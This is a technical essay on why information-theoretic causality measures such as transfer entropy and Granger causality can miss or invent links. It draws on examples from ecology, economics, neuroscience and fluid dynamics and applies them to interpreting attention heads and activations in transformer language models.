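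Researchers usually measure usable information with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, u and v, and the next layer computes 3u. A linear probe can recover v perfectly, yet changing v has no effect on the output.

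A powerful probe may also compute something that the model has not. If an activation contains the numbers 17 and 25, a large probe could learn to add them and output 42, even if the model never computed the sum. A linear probe is less likely to do this, but it can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of Shannon information but little usable information. Ideally, the probe could extract only what the model's next layer can.

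Real models sometimes leave information in their activations unused. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites evidence that probes can find the correct answer in a model's activations even when the model writes a wrong one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) studied the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on arithmetic problems. Activations from that reasoning often contained enough information to elicit the correct answer, even when the original answer was wrong.

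This gap also weakens the theoretical argument for thinking tokens. Qian and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error rate, and the limit falls as the activations carry more information about the answer. Their proof assumes a predictor that makes the best possible use of the activations, so a model that ignores part of that information can exceed the limit.

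## What happens to transfer entropy and Granger causality in a deterministic system?

In a deterministic system, the transfer entropy from one component to another can be zero even if the first completely controls the second. Transfer entropy and Granger causality both measure how much a source's past improves a prediction of the target, and the target's own past and the other recorded variables may already predict it perfectly. Apart from sampling error, the score is then positive only if the analyst has left some of that information out of the prediction.

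### Conditioning on a whole layer

Let T₁ be the whole residual stream, at every token position, as it enters a layer, and let T₂ be the stream as it leaves. The layer computes T₂ from T₁ with no randomness, so H(T₂|T₁) is zero. For any other component S whose output depends only on the prompt,

I(T₂;S|T₁) = H(T₂|T₁) − H(T₂|T₁,S) = 0 − 0 = 0

If S is in an earlier layer, this zero makes sense. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) shows that in a layered network, every path of influence from an earlier layer to a later one passes through each layer between them. Changing S while holding T₁ fixed would therefore have no effect on T₂, even in a network with noise.

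The zero is misleading if S is a head inside the layer. Overwriting the head's output changes T₂, so the head directly influences it. But the head computes its output from T₁, so an observer who knows T₁ learns nothing new from that output.

An analyst who conditions on a single tanh neuron as the past, instead of a whole layer, can also get zero for every transfer entropy in the network. The neuron's exact value can identify the input, which determines every other activation.

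### Two bits that swap places

In an example from Ay and Polani, two components copy each other's value at every step. They start with opposite values, so each alternates between 0 and 1. Because each component's own past already predicts its next value, the transfer entropy is zero for any length of history, even though each component takes its value entirely from the other.

If the bits start as two independent fair bits, *a* and *b*, the result depends on the length of the history.

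| Step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* |
| 2 | *b* | *a* |
| 3 | *a* | *b* |

Suppose an analyst at step 2 wants to predict X at step 3, which will be *a*. X's present value is *b*, which gives no information about *a*, while Y's present value is *a*. If the calculation conditions only on X's present value, the transfer entropy from Y to X is therefore 1 bit. If it also conditions on X's value at step 1, which was *a*, Y adds no information and the transfer entropy is 0, even though the link from Y to X is the same.

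The shorter history seems right for the swapping bits, but a different system could produce exactly the same record. If each bit repeated its own value from two steps earlier, there would be no link between them, and the 1 bit calculated with the shorter history would be wrong. Ay and Polani make the same point about their alternating bits, each of which could be inverting its own last value. No calculation from the record alone can be right about both systems. Forcing Y to 0 would tell them apart, because X would then become 0 at the next step only if the bits were swapping.

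Occasional copying errors make the transfer entropy positive for longer histories too. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability ε, and let h(ε) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. X's next value is a copy of Y's present value, which is itself a copy of X's value one step before that. X's next value therefore differs from Y's present value with probability ε, and from X's own value two steps earlier with probability 2ε(1 − ε). With two past values, the transfer entropy is h(2ε(1 − ε)) − h(ε).

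| Chance of a copying error | Transfer entropy with one past value (bits) | With two past values (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 12% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

With two past values, the score peaks when about one copy in eight is wrong, and it falls as the link becomes more reliable than that. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) describes a system with influence in only one direction, where transfer entropy likewise vanishes both when the updates are pure noise and when they are exact.

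Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, reject transfer entropy as a measure of causal strength for this reason. They argue that if a variable has only one direct cause, the strength of that link should equal the mutual information between the variable and its cause, regardless of how the cause got its value. For the swapping system, the column for one past value gives this mutual information. They add that noise in the copying makes transfer entropy positive, but its size is still wrong.

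### False transfer from bins and linear fits

Rounding can produce a positive score even when there is no influence. Suppose T₁ is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and T₂ is an exact copy. A component S reads the second binary digit of T₁ but doesn't write its result anywhere, so deleting S would change nothing.

Sorting a number into two equal bins records its first binary digit, and sorting it into four records its first two. If the analyst uses two bins for T₁ and four for T₂, T₁'s bin leaves the second digit of T₂ unknown, and S reveals it. S therefore appears to transfer 1 bit to T₂. If the analyst uses four bins for T₁ as well, the measured transfer entropy is 0.

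Using the same bins for both layers does not solve the problem in general. Suppose the network instead doubles T₁ and drops the whole-number part, so that the first binary digit of T₂ is the second binary digit of T₁. With two bins per layer, S again appears to transfer 1 bit. Finer bins only move the error to components that read later digits. With four bins per layer, S scores 0, but another idle component that reads the third digit scores 1 bit.

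Repeated doubling also shows how bins can make a deterministic process look random. If an observer records only the first digit at each step, the record looks like a series of fair coin flips, even though the starting number determines all of it. Runge (2016) explains in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* that the entropy of such a record depends on the size of the bins. If the entropy settles at a finite value above zero as the bins shrink, the system is chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow quickly. In a deterministic system that is not chaotic, the full past leaves no uncertainty about the next value. Analysts still have to choose the bins in newer methods, such as the one in *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán, 2025).

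Granger's linear regressions don't use bins, but they can give a similarly wrong result. Suppose a neuron receives a normally distributed input x with variance 1 and outputs ReLU(x), while an idle component computes |x|. The input fully determines the neuron's output, but a linear regression of that output on x leaves an error variance of 0.09 because a straight line cannot represent ReLU. Adding the idle component to the regression removes all the error and makes F infinite, because ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2.

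### Granger's restriction and separability

Granger wrote in 1969 that his theory was "not relevant for nonstochastic variables". The paper illustrates this with two series that grow steadily. For example, X could be 2, 4, 6, 8 and Y could be 6, 9, 12, 15. Each value of X is then exactly the previous value of X plus 2, and also exactly two-thirds of the previous value of Y. Granger saw no way to decide whether Y was a cause of X. Choosing the simpler rule doesn't settle the question, because neither rule is clearly simpler and Granger saw no reason to expect economic laws to be simple. Under his definition, if a series can be predicted exactly from its own past, no other series causes it.

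Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012) developed this into a broader objection in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*. Granger's test requires what they call separability: information about a cause appears only in the cause's own series, so removing that series removes the information. In a deterministic system whose parts interact, the affected variable also carries information about its cause. They base this on Takens' theorem, which shows that, under general conditions, enough past values of one variable can reconstruct the state of the whole system.

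*Supplementary Materials for Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates this with a model of two species:

X′ = 3.9 X (1 − X − βY)

Y′ = 3.7 Y (1 − Y − 0.2X)

Here X and Y are the present sizes of the two populations, X′ and Y′ are their sizes at the next step, and β sets how strongly Y holds back the growth of X. Suppose β is 0.1, X is 0.5 and Y is 0.4. At the next step, X is 0.897. An analyst who knows the equations but has recorded only X can predict the value after that:

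1. Put 0.5 and 0.897 into the first equation and solve for Y's earlier value, which is 0.4.
2. Use the second equation to calculate Y's present value, 0.74.
3. Put 0.897 and 0.74 into the first equation to get X's next value, 0.101.

Two past values of X are therefore enough to predict X exactly, so adding Y's past cannot improve the prediction. A Granger test with a perfect predictor would indicate that Y does not affect X.

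Actual Granger tests use imperfect predictors. Sugihara and colleagues ran the standard linear test on a similar model in which Y affected X only weakly. The test missed that link with 300 data points. With 3,000 it found the links in both directions, but it used 23 past values of each variable, while the model depends on only one. It probably got the right answer only because the linear predictor could not carry out the reconstruction above, so Y's record could still reduce its errors.

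More data did not always help. In another model, two populations shared a randomly varying environment but did not interact. The linear test correctly found no interaction with 300 data points but wrongly found one with 3,000.

### Convergent cross mapping and an equation-based alternative

Sugihara and colleagues proposed a test that reverses Granger's reasoning. If X influences Y, Y's record should contain traces of X, so they try to estimate X from Y. For example, we can infer something about past weather from fish populations, but we can't infer the state of the fish from the weather. In the two-species model, the first step in reconstructing Y from X's record is to divide by β, so the reconstruction fails when β is zero and Y has no effect on X.

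The method, convergent cross mapping, tests whether X influences Y in four steps.

1. Describe each moment by Y's present value and a few of its past values.
2. For a given moment, find the other moments in the record when Y's recent history was most similar.
3. Average the values of X at those moments, giving the closest matches the most weight, and use the result as an estimate of X.
4. Correlate the estimates with the true values, and repeat with longer records. If X influences Y, the correlation should rise with the length of the record and then level off.

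The last step is the "convergent" part. A longer record contains closer matches, so the estimates should improve if Y carries information about X's state.

Sugihara and colleagues applied this method to Californian records of sardine catches, anchovy catches and sea temperature. Each species' catch record contained information about temperature but not about the other species. They concluded that temperature influences both species and that the two species do not interact. A linear Granger test on the same data suggested that sardines influence sea temperature.

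The method has limits, several of which its developers acknowledge. Noise and short records limit how far the estimates can improve, and the method works best when a few variables can describe the system. It also detects indirect influence, so foxes and grass would appear linked if foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass. If one variable controls another so strongly that the second just follows the first, each can be estimated from the other, and influence appears to run in both directions.

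The alternating bits are an extreme case. They always have opposite values, so either one reveals the other, whether they copy each other or each inverts itself.

This problem is hard to avoid within a forward pass, because the prompt determines every activation. If two neurons each give a different output for every prompt, the exact value of one determines the other, whichever comes first and whether or not they are connected, so looking for traces of one in the other does not reveal the direction of influence. A recurrent network that runs without further input is closer to the systems the method was designed for.

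Another approach starts from the system's equations, which researchers know exactly for a neural network. In *A general theory to estimate Information transfer in nonlinear systems*, Pires, Docquier and Vannitsem (2023) calculate how fast a variable's entropy changes and subtract the rate at which it would change if the other variables were frozen. They attribute the difference to information transfer from the other variables. This transfer can be positive or negative even in a system without noise.

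The transfer can still be zero when one variable influences another. In a large collection of identical weights bouncing on frictionless springs, for example, each weight's velocity determines how its position changes. But if positions and velocities across the collection follow independent bell curves that stay the same over time, the entropy of position never changes. The rule for calculating the entropy change with velocities frozen also gives zero, so the transfer from velocity to position is zero.

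### What noise and sampled tokens restore

If a researcher adds independent noise inside a network, each component has some variation that the rest of the network does not determine. Suppose the researcher adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to head A's output and τ to a later head B's output. B's output includes A's output multiplied by w, plus a part that depends only on the stream entering A's layer. If the analyst conditions on that stream, then

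T(A→B) = ½ log₂(1 + w²σ²/τ²)

With w, σ and τ all equal to 1, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. If σ is 0, the transfer entropy is also 0. Variation in A's output between prompts does not affect it, because the analyst has already conditioned on everything that determines this variation. A head that gave the same output for every prompt, apart from the added noise, would also have a transfer entropy of 0.5 bits. Making A's noise ten times as large raises the transfer entropy to 3.3 bits without changing any weight.

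The score therefore measures how well a disturbance at A reaches B, relative to the noise at B. The researcher has created the disturbance, so the method is no longer purely observational. Runge applies the same idea to systems that have natural noise, treating the noise that enters one variable as a perturbation and measuring how much information about it reaches another. Ay and Polani compare injected noise to the dye that hydrologists use to trace a river. They caution that information does not add up as water does, so the injected noise does not directly measure the flow in the undisturbed system.

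The noise has to affect the network's own computation, because adding it only to the recordings leaves the network deterministic. Scores can still become positive in that case, but only because the noisy recordings no longer capture the full past.

Sampling tokens adds real randomness to text generation, but all the components share it. Suppose a model samples one of two equally likely tokens and then takes it as input. In the next forward pass, every head whose output reveals which token was sampled carries the same bit. If the analyst conditions only on the text before that token, an early head of this kind appears to transfer 1 bit to every later one, even if the later head gets the token directly from the residual stream and uses nothing from the early head. If the analyst also conditions on the sampled token, every activation is fixed and the transfer entropy is zero.

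Sampling can therefore show which components respond to a token, but not which of them pass the information on. Varying the prompts has the same limitation. To separate the components' effects, a researcher has to vary them independently, by adding separate noise to each or changing them one at a time.

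## How do hidden common causes and imperfect measurement create false links?

Sorting values into bins can make one component appear to influence another when it does not. Economists and neuroscientists have found four other causes of such false links: a hidden common driver, noisy measurements, sampling that is slower than the process, and behaviour that anticipates the future. The first two matter most in a transformer, where every component reads the same residual stream.

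### A hidden driver with two delays

Suppose a hidden series Z affects Y after one step and X after two. Y reacts to each change in Z before X does, so Y's past helps predict X. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, explain that transfer entropy then appears to run from the series with the shorter delay to the one with the longer delay, even if neither affects the other.

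Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, simulated two series, X and Y, that did not affect each other. Each depended on its own previous two values plus a random input at every step. Y's input at one step had a correlation of 0.4 with X's input at the next, as if both came partly from the same hidden source.

Y's past reveals its latest input, which explains 0.4², or 16%, of the variance of X's next input. F from Y to X is therefore −ln(1 − 0.16) = 0.17. This is the system's true F, not an estimation error, so more data makes the false link more statistically significant. Arai found that the ordinary test inevitably indicates a link when the sample is large.

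When the shared input reached both series at the same step, the test gave no more false links than expected by chance. That is reassuring only if the hidden source's past values don't help predict its later ones. Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* that two sensors measuring the same signal with separate noise can each help predict the other.

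### Noise in the driver's record

Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007), in *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, showed that measurement noise can make influence appear to run backwards. In their simulation Y drives X:

Xₜ = 0.4Xₜ₋₁ + 0.6Yₜ₋₁ + noise with standard deviation 0.2

Yₜ = 0.9Yₜ₋₁ + noise with standard deviation 1

They then added measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to X and 2.5 to Y. The errors on Y had a larger variance (6.25) than Y itself (5.3). From 100 runs of 50 steps each, they concluded that the noise had completely reversed the direction, so that X appeared to drive Y and Y did not appear to drive X.

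Because X responds to Y, X's record contains information about Y that is one step late but much less noisy than Y's own record. X's past therefore helps predict Y, which creates a false link from X to Y. Nalatore and colleagues proved that only noise in the record of the driver, Y, can create this false link, while noise in either record can hide the true link from Y to X.

The values of F implied by their equations, with no sampling error, show a less complete reversal.

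| Measurement errors | Past values used | F from Y to X (true link) | F from X to Y (false link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Many | 2.37 | 0 |
| As in the simulation | One of each series | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| As in the simulation | Many | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The noise removes most of the true link's score and creates a false link with a similar score. Which link looks stronger depends on how many past values the analyst includes.

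Their remedy is to estimate the noise and remove it before testing. The method uses a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, and alternates between estimating the true series and estimating the size of the errors. It improved the results in their simulations. But it can separate signal from error only because the signal carries over from step to step and the errors do not, so it cannot do so if each sample is a separate prompt.

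### Sampling too slowly

Granger warned in 1969 that a simple causal mechanism can look like feedback if the samples are too far apart in time. In *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, Barnett and Seth (2016) explain that he meant feedback within a single sampling interval, but delayed feedback can also appear.

Suppose each value of Y has a correlation of 0.8 with the value three steps earlier and is otherwise random. X copies Y's previous value and has no effect on Y. If an observer records every step, X's past adds nothing to a prediction of Y from Y's own past.

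Now suppose the observer records only the even steps. The best predictor of Y at step 10 is Y at step 7, which is missing, but X at step 8 is a copy of it. The best predictor left in Y's own record is step 4, which has a correlation of only 0.64 with step 10. Adding X's past reduces the error variance from 59% of Y's variance to 36%, so F from X to Y is 0.49. F from Y to X is also 0.49, so a one-way influence looks like equally strong influence in both directions.

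Functional MRI can create false links because it typically takes a measurement every second or two, while signals pass between neurons in milliseconds. *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?* reports simulations in which noise and slow sampling produced positive scores between signals with no Granger causality at the neural level. Modelling the scanner more carefully may not help. The method in *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* accounts for measurement noise and the slow response of blood flow, but it can still infer an influence in the wrong direction when the data are sparsely sampled.

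Faster sampling does help. In *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates*, Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues (2014) scanned volunteers doing a simple visual and motor task. Raising the sampling rate 20-fold, to one measurement every 100 milliseconds, significantly improved their estimates of influence between brain regions.

The blood's response peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity, but this delay need not create false links. The response cannot create them if the original signal can be recovered from present and past measurements alone. In *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function*, Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found that three standard models of blood flow meet this condition for a wide range of realistic settings. They still list slow sampling as a possible source of false links.

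A researcher can avoid this error within a forward pass by recording every layer.

### Forecasts that move first

People who act on forecasts can create a false link like the one between a falling barometer and the storm that follows. Suppose it rains on half of days, at random, and a shop orders umbrellas the day before it expects rain. If the shop's forecasts are right 90% of the time, the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from orders to rain and zero from rain to orders.

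One series can even drive another and still lag behind it. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) describes a system in which X follows the rule Xₜ₊₁ = 4Xₜ(1 − Xₜ), and Y depends partly on the values X will take under this rule. When this dependence is strongest, Y's next value comes from applying the rule twice to X's present value, so Y reaches each value one step before X does.

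| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Y | – | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Suppose an observer records only whether each value is above one half. X's record then looks like a series of fair coin flips, and each entry in Y's record gives the next entry in X's. The transfer entropy is 1 bit from Y to X and zero from X to Y, however much history is included, even though X completely controls Y and Y has no effect on X. With exact values, the transfer entropy from Y to X falls to zero because X's present value already determines its next one.

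Analysts can make a similar mistake with language models. When a model reads a text that a person wrote, its activations often predict the next word. If an analyst conditions on only the last few words, the activations will appear to influence what the person wrote. When the model generates the text, its activations do determine the probabilities of the next word. The recorded activations and words could be identical in both cases.

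### The shared residual stream

In a transformer, a feature that an early layer writes to the residual stream can remain there for many layers. If head A in layer 2 and head B in layer 5 both read the feature, A reads it before B, as in Arai's simulation. An analyst who treats depth as time may conclude that A influences B.

Let R be the strength of such a feature, with variance 1 across prompts. Heads A and B each output R plus independent noise of variance 1, and neither affects the other. The heads are deterministic, so the "noise" stands for unrelated features that only one of them reads. All the variables are Gaussian.

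The correlation between A and B is 1/2, so their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 1/4) = 0.21 bits. Given R, only the independent noise remains, so the mutual information is zero.

Now suppose the analyst has recorded only S, a summary equal to R plus noise of variance 1. Knowing S removes only half of R's variance. The remaining half still affects both heads, so their correlation given S is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 and their conditional mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 1/9) = 0.085 bits.

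A's output is in effect a second noisy reading of R, and two readings predict B better than one. To test for a link, the analyst multiplies F by the number of samples and compares the result with 3.84, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. Here F is −ln(1 − 1/9) = 0.118, so 100 samples give about 11.8, well above the threshold.

A better summary only postpones the error.

| Noise variance in the summary | Share of R's variance it explains | Information between A and B given the summary (bits) | Samples needed to reach 3.84 |
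|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0% | 0.21 | 14 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.085 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.005 | 550 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.00007 | 40,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | Never |

Prompts are easy to produce, so an analyst can collect 40,000 samples. Checking the score's size as well as its significance would help in the last rows, but not in the row with noise variance 1, where the false link is as large as many real ones could be.

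### Why recording everything does not settle it

A researcher can record every activation in a transformer exactly, so in principle no cause is hidden and no measurement is noisy. But conditioning on these activations is difficult because there are thousands of numbers at each token position. Analysts usually replace each vector with its norm (its length) or with a few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. These summaries are imperfect, so they act like measurement noise.

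A norm may contain no information about a feature's value. Suppose the stream contains a feature that is either +1 or −1, in a direction that no other feature uses. Both values add the same amount to the norm. If A and B each copy the feature, their mutual information is 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit after conditioning on the norm.

Principal components keep the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones the heads read. A feature may account for 1% of the variance in the stream but half the variance in both heads' outputs. If the analyst drops that feature, the score is the same as it would be without a summary.

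There is a close parallel in fluid dynamics. In *Causality of energy-containing eddies in wall turbulence*, Lozano-Durán, Bae and Encinar (2019) simulated a turbulent flow, so they had its velocity at every grid point. To make transfer entropy manageable, they reduced the flow near a wall to six signals, each measuring the energy in one pattern of motion. Together the signals account for about half of the kinetic energy in the region studied, and they don't include the patterns' locations. Lozano-Durán and colleagues warn that neglected variables could have "profound consequences" for the causes the method finds.

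Conditioning on the full stream vector creates the opposite problem, because it makes the scores for real links zero too. The analyst therefore has to leave something out to get useful scores, and a false link can appear whenever two components both depend on what is missing.

### What the remedies leave behind

Conditioning on more series removes a false link caused by a hidden common driver if the added series include the driver and record it accurately. *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors* (2019) included the common driver as a third series, but in simulations with 300 samples the rate of false links still ranged from low to high depending on the conditions.

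The amount of data needed also grows quickly with each added series. Wibral and colleagues describe methods that avoid this by adding one source at a time and keeping only those that improve the prediction. In the example with R, such a method would keep both S and A, because each adds 0.085 bits to what the other provides.

Several summaries can be better than one if their errors are independent. Ten summaries like S would work as well as one with a noise variance of 0.1. But if every summary omits the same part of the stream, adding more does not help.

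Arai's correction aims to remove the effect of a hidden input without recording it. It estimates the part of Y that Y's own past does not predict, then adds this estimate to both regressions for X, the one with Y's past and the one without. Y's past counts as a cause only if it still improves the prediction of X. In simulations, the correction removed the false link in large samples, but it sometimes failed with 75 samples and missed more real links than the ordinary test. It assumes that X does not affect Y and that the hidden input has no memory.

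The correction fails if Y's past does not help predict Y, because the estimated input is then identical to Y and the regression cannot separate Y's influence from that of the hidden source. It also fails for a component recorded once per prompt, because its value on one prompt does not help predict its value on the next.

In another test, Winkler and colleagues calculate F from X to Y minus F from Y to X, then repeat the calculation with the data reversed in time. If X drives Y, the reversal should reduce the difference. They proved this for a one-way linear link between two series measured without noise. If the two series are only mixtures of independent signals, as when two electrodes on the scalp pick up the same brain activity, their covariances are the same in both directions of time, so the difference does not change.

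In 300 simulated runs per setting, mostly with 2,000 points each, this test almost eliminated the false links caused by added noise, and it gave none when sampling was too slow. It did not rule out a hidden common cause. If Y copies a hidden series after one step and X copies it after two, X always equals Y's previous value. The data are then the same as if X were copying Y, whether they are read forward or backward in time.

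Time reversal does not help with two components, A and B, that are recorded once per prompt. Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so swapping A and B while conditioning on the same summary gives the same score whether or not the link is real.

Shuffled surrogates address a different error, the tendency of small samples to produce positive scores. The analyst randomly reorders the source's values many times and checks whether the original score is unusually high compared with the shuffled scores. In a version of this method, Lozano-Durán and colleagues subtracted the transfer entropy they obtained after shuffling the source in time.

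Shuffling does not remove confounding, because it breaks the source's connection to the common driver as well as any connection to the target. In the example with R, shuffling A across prompts gives test statistics that average about 1, so the original 11.8 still looks like strong evidence of a link. Shuffling A only among prompts with nearly the same value of R would preserve the driver's effect and show that the link is false, but the analyst would need an accurate record of R to do this.

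## When do these measures miss or misstate a real influence?

A component can control another and still score zero on these measures. This happens in deterministic systems when the analyst conditions on too much. It can also happen in noisy systems, for example when the target responds only to a combination of sources, when two sources carry the same signal, or when one source cancels the effect of another. A score above zero can also misrepresent how much a source matters.

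The table shows four small circuits, each with two sources and one target. In the first three, every source is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the last, R is 0 or 1 with equal probability and C is always −R. The score is the mutual information between a source and the target, which equals the transfer entropy if the sources take fresh values at every step and the target has no memory.

| Target | Score for each source alone (bits) | Score given the other source (bits) | Effect of changing one source while holding the other fixed |
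|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two independent bits | 0 | 1 | Target always flips |
| AND of two independent bits | 0.31 | 0.5 | Target flips half the time |
| Sum of two identical bits | 1 | 0 | Target changes by 1 |
| R + C | 0 | 0 | Target changes by 1 |

### Sources that act together

*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) illustrates the XOR case with a general who must send a one-bit order through two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. The general can flip a coin, give the result to one lieutenant, and give the other the XOR of that result and the order. Neither lieutenant learns the order, but the recipient can recover it by combining the two bits. If either lieutenant changes their bit, the recipient gets the opposite order. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami compare XOR to the one-time pad, which encrypts messages in the same way.

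Whether an input scores zero depends on the data as well as the gate. Suppose Z = X XOR Y, and a researcher's prompts make Y equal to 1 nine times in ten, while X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Z is then usually the opposite of X, so X scores 0.53 bits. Y still scores zero, because Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Y is. The researcher could conclude from these scores that only X matters, although the gate treats its two inputs identically.

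In an AND gate, the two inputs' scores miss less of the influence, and their sum is only 0.19 bits below the output's entropy. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami found the same shortfall, which they call obfuscation, in all eight gates that are versions of AND or OR. The scores were correct in the six gates where at most one input affects the output.

Joint effects also occur outside logic gates. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, showed that they are common in linear Gaussian systems, even when the sources are uncorrelated. For example, suppose a target is the sum of two independent sources and some noise, each with variance 1. Each source alone provides 0.29 bits about the target, but together they provide 0.79 bits, which is 0.21 more than the sum of their separate contributions. Barrett attributes the gap to the logarithm in the mutual information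 formula. The contributions do add up when they are measured as reductions in variance, since each source removes one of the target's three units of variance and the two together remove two.

### Who gets credit for a joint effect

James and colleagues argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow, which they define as information in Y that comes solely from X's past. In their first example, X is a fresh coin flip at every step, and Y's next value is the XOR of the present values of X and Y. Neither X's past nor Y's past alone helps predict Y's next value, but together they determine it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit.

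The same is true in the other order, since X's past alone does not help predict Y, and adding Y's past removes all the uncertainty. The bit therefore comes from X and Y together, but an analyst using transfer entropy would credit it entirely to X.

In the second example from James and colleagues, X and Y are each a new coin flip at every step, and a third series, Z, is the XOR of their previous values. The transfer entropy from either source to Z is zero. Conditional transfer entropy gives 1 bit for each source, or 2 bits in total, although Z has an entropy of only 1 bit. They conclude that these measures can overestimate flow and underestimate influence.

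The order in which the inputs are credited also matters for an AND gate. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated the scores for a gate that combines an outside source with the target's own previous value, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outside source gets 0.5 bits and the target's past gets 0.31, which add up to the output's full 0.81 bits. The split is uneven even though swapping the two inputs would not change the output.

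Tehrani-Saleh and Adami nevertheless defend the formula for transfer entropy. They attribute the errors to Shannon's mutual information, which relates two variables at a time and so cannot capture a dependence among three. Their position differs little from that of James and colleagues, who extend their criticism to every measure based on conditional mutual information and accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another.

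The reply doesn't help an analyst choose a measure, and it is slightly unfair to Shannon's, which correctly gives 1 bit of mutual information between Z and the pair (X, Y). It is hard to divide that bit between the sources, as information decomposition attempts to do, and to find the right pair to test. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, the 132 heads before the last layer form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three. Testing every pair would not be enough, because if a target is the XOR of three independent fair bits, every pair of those bits has zero mutual information with it.

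James and colleagues add that the usual way of drawing the results adds to the problem. In the second example, any two of X, Y and Z are independent, so a network diagram that links each dependent pair would show three unconnected dots. They suggest hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes.

Even an intervention can miss an XOR gate if the researcher looks only at averages. Forcing X to 1 on randomly chosen prompts leaves Z equal to 1 half the time, just as before. Running the same prompt twice, once with each value of X, reveals the effect because Z flips every time.

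### Heads that carry the same signal

Conditioning on the other input reveals each input's influence in an XOR gate, but conditioning hides the influence of duplicate heads. If a later head adds the outputs of two identical heads, the measure is zero for each one when conditioned on the other, yet deleting either would halve the later head's output.

Critics had objected that Granger causality is zero when the target's past fully determines the source. Barrett and Barnett reply that the zero is correct, because such a source is redundant and has no independent influence on the target. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a source adds to a prediction, but misleading if a researcher takes the zero to mean that an attention head can be safely deleted.

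Without the conditioning, heads that carry the signal but don't affect the target would also score above zero. An analyst therefore needs to know how much the heads overlap before interpreting either kind of score.

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence. The study recorded the queries, keys and values of attention heads on 150 passages of web text, about 30,000 tokens, and used linear regression to predict each head's vectors from those of a few other heads in the same or earlier layers. For keys in Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions explained on average 71% of the variance (R² = 0.71) with three well-chosen heads and 76% with five.

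Training produces this overlap. A single head explained on average less than 5% of the variance in another head's keys before training, and typically half or slightly more afterward. In OLMo-2 7B, the best predictors were mostly in other layers at first, but increasingly in the same layer as training continued.

Conditioning on other heads can greatly reduce a source's score when those heads overlap with the source. Suppose a later head adds a source with variance 1 to independent noise with variance 1, and all the variables are Gaussian. Without conditioning on other heads, the source scores 0.5 bits. If other heads explain 76% of the source's variance, conditioning on them reduces the score to 0.16 bits, even though the later head uses the source in the same way.

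However, the 0.76 is for keys. Values, which make up a head's output, overlap less because the matrices that produce them stayed nearly orthogonal between heads throughout training.

The copies are also inexact. In the study, replacing the keys and values of half the heads with predictions from the other half lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of mathematics tests, replacing only keys lowered Llama's score by 2.0 points, and replacing only values lowered it by 4.3. Partial duplication therefore seems common, at least in keys, but the study does not show that heads are often similar enough to reduce a conditional score to zero.

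### Influences that cancel

These measures can miss influences that cancel each other out. Suppose one head writes a feature R to the residual stream, another head writes C = −R, and a later head, B, reads only their sum. B's output is then the same for every prompt, so no source can score above zero, whether the analyst tests it alone, in a group or after conditioning on other components. But deleting C would make B's output vary with R.

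Many methods of causal inference assume that effects do not cancel exactly. This assumption, called faithfulness, means that two variables are independent only if the pattern of causal links requires them to be. The usual justification is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the strengths of two effects were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they add up to exactly zero would be zero.

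One influence can consistently cancel another when something in the system works to produce that result. Economists call this Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman, who used the analogy to discuss how a central bank controls the money supply. A good thermostat runs the furnace harder when it is cold outside, which keeps the indoor temperature constant. An observer would find that the furnace setting is closely related to the outdoor temperature, but that neither is related to the indoor temperature, although both affect it.

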